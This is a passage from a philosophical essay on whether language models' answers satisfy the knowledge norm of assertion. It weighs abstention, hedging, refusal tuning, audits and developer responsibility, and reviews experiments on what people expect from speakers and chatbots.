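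Requiring certificates reduces the number of questions the system answers. Proven bounds on a network's scores tend to widen with each layer, and for large language models they become too loose to certify anything. Jülich therefore presents the full version as an ideal and suggests adding a certifying layer to an ordinary model. He gives no measurements of how often such a system would abstain. As a hypothetical example, suppose certificates are available for 600 of 1,000 accepted answers, and 10 of those 600 are wrong. If the rule withholds the other 400 answers, of which 40 are wrong and 360 are right, it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 9 times the credit for a right one.

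Jülich argues that in high-stakes domains unwarranted confidence often does more harm than restraint, but he also describes harms from abstention. Frustrated users may turn to less careful models. People who are poorly represented in the data may receive "Undetermined" more often and face delays or extra scrutiny as a result. A company could also avoid awkward questions by declaring a narrow scope or allowing little computation for the check.

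### Whether "probably" meets the norm

A speaker who knows the odds of a lottery can say "Your ticket almost certainly lost" even when she should not say "Your ticket did not win". A system could likewise add to each accepted answer that about 95% of such answers are right. This claim is about a class of answers, and an audit can support it well. If the audit finds 50 errors in a random sample of 1,000 answers, the true share of right answers is between 93% and 97% with 95% confidence. A critic could raise the lottery objection against that 5% chance of error, but the wider range of 90% to 98% has a chance of error below one in 100,000, and anyone who denied that we can know the share lies in that range would have to give up most statistical knowledge.

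The hedge "probably *p*" is harder to assess because it does not say which class of answers the probability is based on. Suppose the developer knows that the model gets only 40% of doses for rare drugs right. Saying that such a dose is "probably" correct because 95% of all accepted answers are right would be misleading, and most likely false. The hedge expresses knowledge only if *p* is probable on all the relevant evidence, including evidence about the narrower class. A model that writes "probably" by default, whatever the evidence, breaks the norm just as a model that asserts too much does.

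Some philosophers think that "probably *p*" expresses the speaker's confidence and does not describe anything as probable. If they are right, the knowledge norm might not apply to it, and calibration would be the more natural standard.

Hedging can therefore make an answer proper when the unhedged assertion is not, but the user learns less. Someone who hears that a dose is probably safe knows something about the odds but still doesn't know whether the dose is safe. For high-stakes claims, Jülich would not accept the hedge either. He treats "It is likely that the minister was corrupt" as effectively a verdict.

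### What each method adds

On Goldman's theory, a reliable process gives justified answers whether or not anyone has measured its reliability. A model that has passed a held-out audit therefore gives answers no more justified than those of an equally reliable model that nobody has audited. The developer does learn about the model from the audit, including the error rates needed to hedge its answers honestly.

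A threshold outside the model raises the share of correct answers among those users see, but does not change how the model reached them. It is the method most exposed to the lottery objection, though how exposed depends largely on the score it uses. Semantic entropy measures whether repeated attempts agree, which is part of what safety requires, while the probability of one answer's tokens is a weaker indicator of that agreement. Goldman also counts only operations inside the believer as part of the process, so on his theory a filter contributes to justification only if the knower is the whole system, including the filter.

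Refusal tuning depends on how the developer labels the questions. If one lucky guess is enough for the label "known", training encourages the model to keep guessing. Requiring ten right answers out of ten excludes most lucky guesses and favours questions the model answers consistently. However, a model can still pass by relying on a stereotype that happens to give the right answer, and the test doesn't cover other wordings of a question unless the developer adds them.

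Reinforcement learning can improve how a model produces answers, as it did when TruthRL's model learned to use retrieved documents better. This is a gain on a theory of knowledge that considers an answer's whole history. But a lucky right answer earns the same reward as a well-founded one, and TruthRL's answer threshold of 0.5 is much too low to meet the safety condition for knowledge.

Trained confidence statements are enough to justify saying "probably *p*" if they are calibrated for the kind of question being asked, but no level of stated confidence turns a probable answer into a known one.

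Source checking comes closest to providing knowledge because it adds evidence about the claim itself. If a model guesses correctly, and the system asserts the answer only after finding it in an accurate, independent source, the assertion no longer depends on a lucky guess. A source may still be wrong, or the judging model may misread it. People run similar risks when they look something up in a reference book, and most would still say they know it afterward.

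## Who must meet the norm when the model cannot tell what it knows

The knowledge norm is a rule for speakers. Suppose a system's answer is true and well founded, but the model cannot tell. A critic might still object that the model had no right to state it outright. Whether that objection is fair depends on what the norm requires of a speaker, and on whether the speaker is the model, its developer or nobody.

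### Conforming to the norm and following it

A speaker conforms to the knowledge norm if she knows the things she asserts. She follows the norm if it also guides her, so that she would keep quiet if she did not know. A driver with a broken speedometer may stay under the speed limit by luck, in which case she conforms to the limit without following it. If her employer has fitted the car with a limiter, she no longer conforms by luck, but her employer used the speed limit to decide how fast the car can go, and she did not.

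A model trained by outside validation is in a similar position. If the training works and the model's answers can express knowledge at all, it may conform to the norm most of the time without checking whether it knows anything. The comparison with the limiter is not exact, because models have internal signals that help predict whether they are right, and a model trained to abstain may respond to them. Whether this counts as following the norm depends partly on how "following" is defined, but conforming to the norm does not require introspection.

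DeRose's distinction (2002) between primary and secondary propriety separates two things that a model's answer might lack. An assertion has primary propriety if the speaker knows it to be true, and secondary propriety if she, in a passage quoted in *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism*, "reasonably thought she did know". An assertion can have either without the other:

| | Reasonably thinks she knows | Has no good reason to think she knows |
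|---|---|---|
| Knows | Both | Primary only |
| Does not know | Secondary only | Neither |

The man who said he had a cat at home, unaware of the burglary, had only secondary propriety, and a wild guess has neither kind. A model that has learned a fact well but cannot reliably tell that it has would have only primary propriety.

Some philosophers think that only primary propriety matters. Pascal Engel points out that a driver who crosses a yellow line without noticing still gets a fine. Lackey describes an American football quarterback who loses a contact lens and unknowingly steps over the line before throwing the ball. The referee penalises him anyway, but would not if he had stayed behind the line by pure luck. On this view, a model that gives a well-learned answer fully meets the norm, and its inability to tell what it knows is not a fault.

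*Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* replies with an example from basketball, in which a player can break a rule without playing badly. Late in a game, a player on the losing team deliberately fouls to stop the clock, which is against the rules but the right thing to do. However, this player knows he is breaking the rule, whereas the cat owner's excuse is that he did not know. Ordinary moral judgment supports the distinction better. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has done something harmful, but few people would blame her.

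### Whether test results can supply the missing reasons

People can learn that they are reliable without introspection. Someone who has passed a colour-vision test has good reason to trust her judgment that a wire is red. A developer could give a model similar evidence by stating in the prompt that it answers 97% of questions about capital cities correctly. If the model can have reasons at all, it could then infer from that figure that it probably knows the capital of Australia.

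The model would have to use the evidence well. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the models that gained from seeing their earlier failures mostly became more cautious rather than better at choosing. Test results that the developer keeps to itself give the model no reasons, though they may give the developer some.

Williamson holds that a speaker may reasonably assert something she does not know if it is very probable, on her evidence, that she knows it. This condition is stronger than the statement being very probable, so high accuracy is also not quite the right evidence. For example, a given lottery ticket almost certainly lost, but if Williamson is right that nobody can know this from the odds alone, the probability that a speaker who has only the odds knows it is zero.

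A model can likewise be right more often than it knows the answer. Systems A and B, compared earlier, were both right 95% of the time. But at most 90% of system A's answers expressed knowledge, because it guessed the rest, and perhaps none of system B's did, because it could have got any of them wrong. A developer who wants good reason to think that an answer expresses knowledge must therefore test the answer's stability as well as the system's accuracy.

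### Whether anyone can hold a model to the norm

A model that cannot assert anything can neither meet the norm nor break it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current models cannot make assertions. They hold that a system can do so only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and if the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

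A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs need only be statistically likely. Fine-tuning the model for correctness, or for agreement with sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function. Refusal tuning and rewards for right answers plausibly do the same, so outside validation brings a model closer to being able to make assertions.

The second requirement is harder to meet. As Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain the argument, sanctions are possible only under three conditions:

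- The asserter's audience keeps track of its credibility.
- The asserter is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track a chatbot's credibility, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape their behaviour in training. But they argue that losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. To have interests, it would probably have to be conscious or care about something. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a feedback button. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but this would not count as punishment.

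A penalty in reinforcement learning changes the model by making the wrong answer less probable, much as recalibration makes a wrong reading less probable. It looks more like a sanction than recalibration does, because the model loses points, but the points have no fixed meaning. Only the differences between rewards affect training, so a developer can score a wrong answer as −1 or as +9, provided the other rewards move by the same amount. If a negative score harmed the model, the developer could remove the harm by raising every reward equally, and the model would still learn the same behaviour.

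The penalties also come from the wrong source, a program that compares answers with a reference list rather than the model's audience. A user who stops trusting the model after training does not change it by doing so. So on Butlin and Viebahn's account, training penalties can make a model conform to the norm, but they are not sanctions for breaking it. That could change if a future system cared about its own record.

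Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that current models can assert, but for a different reason. He argues that assertion requires the ability to cooperate with the hearer, and that cooperation requires respect, meaning a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer is trying to find out. On his view, people owe respect in return to anyone who respects them in a joint activity. Since they owe language models no such respect, he concludes that models cannot respect them. If he is right, making a model more accurate will never be enough to make it able to assert. But anyone who thinks models cooperate could reject the premise that people owe them no respect in return.

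Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position, that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part. Chatbots can defend their claims and withdraw them when corrected, and they seem to have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs. An adult may correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but would not hold her responsible for the mistake as they would a zookeeper. If models have a similar status, users can judge their answers by the norm, but somebody else will have to take responsibility when those answers fail to meet it.

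### The developer as the speaker

The developer is the obvious candidate, because it meets the conditions for sanctions that its model fails. Users notice which company's chatbot misleads them, the company watches its reputation and retrains its models accordingly, and it loses customers when users stop trusting it.

But if the developer is the speaker, the knowledge norm seems to demand too much. When a chatbot gives the birthplace of a minor Portuguese poet, perhaps nobody at the company has heard of him. The company knows at most how often such answers are right. If it asserts every answer its chatbot gives, it breaks the norm nearly every time, even when the answer is correct and the model has learned it well. A company might know things through its systems, as a newspaper does through its reporters, but reporters know things themselves, and whether the model does is part of what is in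 dispute.

A more developed version of this idea treats the chatbot as a proxy. Philip Nickel (2013) gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. Green and Michel (2022) apply the idea to a police department that implicitly endorses the traffic fines its AI system issues.

Williams and Bayne object that most chatbots have no clear principal, the person whose assertion the proxy delivers. The father chose what his daughter would ask for, but no one at an AI company chooses what the chatbot will say about the poet. The police department counts as a principal only because it endorses whatever the system produces, so the example does not cover general-purpose chatbots. Outside validation could extend such endorsement to some other cases. A hospital that had tested a system's answers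 about drug doses might adopt those answers as its own, but a company that warns users that its chatbot makes mistakes has not endorsed what the chatbot says.

They also discuss a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn about treating chatbots as proxies. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion. Treating a chatbot this way equates it with a talking clock and ignores how much it does on its own. A proxy with more freedom, such as a press officer, makes her own assertions about what her employer believes. She needs all the abilities of an ordinary speaker, and people can sanction her for misrepresenting her employer. This second option fits outside validation especially badly, because the developer has no belief about the poet's birthplace for the chatbot to report.

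Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxies cannot account for what speakers owe to particular hearers. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend, not to the public, that this is true. Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology. If Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks blaming Amazon would be out of place, because the device has to learn and Amazon cannot control each thing it says. The owner expects someone to answer for the false statement, but nobody fits the role, which Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap. We can either extend the concept of responsibility to chatbots, which he finds more attractive, or conclude that they do not really speak.

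The argument is most convincing for a device that keeps changing in its owner's home. But a developer that releases a fixed version of a model can test that version and withhold the kinds of answers it often gets wrong. This gives the developer some control over how often the answers are wrong, though not over each answer. According to HERA's *NIHAI*, a description of a European research project on conversation with AI, Voinea and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can bear responsibility for harm involving chatbots because they keep meaningful control and oversight after release. Löhr himself accepts that Amazon would be liable for a defective product if Alexa's mistakes continued for months. That liability depends on a pattern of errors, which an audit can measure, rather than on any single statement.

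### From a rule for speakers to a design standard

A developer can stand behind a system without asserting each of its answers. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) adopt the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking responsibility for justifying it to others. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things may reliably indicate that something red is nearby, but it takes no such responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of AI, so its output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it.

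The person who must meet the norm could be a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. They don't always have to be able to explain how the system works. It may be enough that they have seen it work reliably over time and that their peers trust their judgment. They remain responsible if someone disputes an answer, and "the machine said so" would not justify it.

Outside validation can let a developer vouch for a system's reliability, though not for each answer. From a good audit, the developer can know that at least 95% of the system's answers to a certain kind of question are right, even though it does not know that the poet was born in Porto. The knowledge norm then suggests a design standard under which the developer must not release unhedged answers to a kind of question until tests have shown that they are reliable enough.

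For example, the standard might require an error rate below 5%, shown with 95% confidence. A developer who checks 300 randomly chosen answers about drug doses may release such answers if no more than eight are wrong. With nine errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate rises above 5%, and the system must hedge or abstain on doses until the developer improves it or gathers better evidence.

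The design standard and the knowledge norm can lead to opposite verdicts. A single false answer breaks the knowledge norm but not the design standard, while a developer that releases untested answers breaks the design standard even if they are all right. The developer can also follow the design standard, not just conform to it, because it can inspect test results in a way that it can't inspect a model's knowledge. It still has to defend its choice of target and question type, which raises the generality problem again.

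A user who acts on one of the wrong answers may still have a complaint, even if the developer met the standard. She relied on a plain statement about her own dose, and the model's average accuracy on other users' questions does little to help her. This is close to Löhr's gap. Löhr allows that a new law can fill some responsibility gaps, though he doubts that people or companies can fill this one. The law could at least decide who pays for the error. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, find that European law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, and only in particular sectors. They propose a broader duty for companies that provide language models, which would apply whether or not the models can assert anything.

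### What people expect of speakers and chatbots

Assertion is a social practice, so what people accept from a speaker is evidence of what its norms are. In *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, Turri reviews experiments that favour the knowledge norm. In one, Maria owns too many watches to remember, so she keeps a very accurate inventory. Someone asks whether she has a certain Rolex, and the inventory lists it. When the inventory was right, nearly all participants thought she should say that she has the watch. When it was wrong, the vast majority thought she should not, although her evidence was the same. When asked what she should say instead, they most often chose the answer that she "probably" has one.

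In another experiment, Alicia thinks, is certain or knows that the water at a beach is safe, depending on the version of the story. The water is safe in every version, but participants tended to agree that she should tell other people so when she knew it, and not when she only thought it or was certain of it. Turri also reports that people judge that the creationist teacher in Lackey's example both believes and knows what she teaches about evolution. This supports defenders of the norm who deny that she is a counterexample.

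Kneer found nearly the opposite in *The norm of assertion*. His first experiment gave 337 participants a story in which June reads the time from a station clock and a friend on the phone asks her for the time. In two versions, the clock stopped weeks ago, but June doesn't know. Different groups judged whether she "should" state the time shown and whether doing so was "appropriate" or "permitted".

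| Stopped clock | June knows the time | She should say it | Appropriate or permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by chance | 34–38% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong | 21–24% | 65% | 85% |

Most participants thus accepted an assertion that they did not regard as knowledge, and even one that was false. A second experiment, about what kind of car a friend drives, gave similar results. Kneer concludes that people expect a speaker to have a justified belief, not knowledge.

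He argues that asking what someone "should" say, as Turri does, sets a higher standard than asking what is appropriate. The wording mattered when the clock was wrong, but it can't explain the whole conflict, because 65% still thought June should give the wrong time. The stories also differ in that Maria's mentions that her inventory is not perfect, while June's gives no hint that the clock might be wrong. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* presents two preregistered experiments against the idea that mentioning fallible evidence explains the earlier results. If such reminders do matter, they would matter for chatbots too, because developers often warn users that chatbots make mistakes.

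The University of Graz describes a preliminary study by Kneer's team in which more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of a flight to Paris and hearing "Gate 42". Most disliked the answer if the person at the counter was guessing, even correctly, but accepted it if the person relied on the flight's usual gate, even if it turned out to be wrong. From a chatbot, they accepted only correct and truthful information.

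In DeRose's terms, the participants granted secondary propriety to the person but not to the chatbot. If this finding holds up, users will not excuse a chatbot's errors just because its developer had good test results, and a design standard that allows 5% of answers to be wrong will not meet their expectations.

The evidence is still thin. The university gives no percentages, and HERA lists the papers that compare chatbots with human speakers as still in preparation. The participants also judged whether the communication succeeded, which is not the same as whether the speaker was entitled to give the answer. They may have assumed that a chatbot could look up that day's gate, which would make relying on the usual one careless. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the person and the chatbot the same information and telling participants so. Other work from the project suggests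 that the subject matters too. Kneer, Loi and Christen compared trust in an AI with trust in an equally able human expert, and found that how well people calibrated their trust varied considerably by domain.

People's dislike of lucky guesses could also matter for training, which often rewards such guesses as much as well-founded answers. If people object when a chatbot guesses, as they do when a person guesses, a developer could not satisfy them just by raising the share of right answers.
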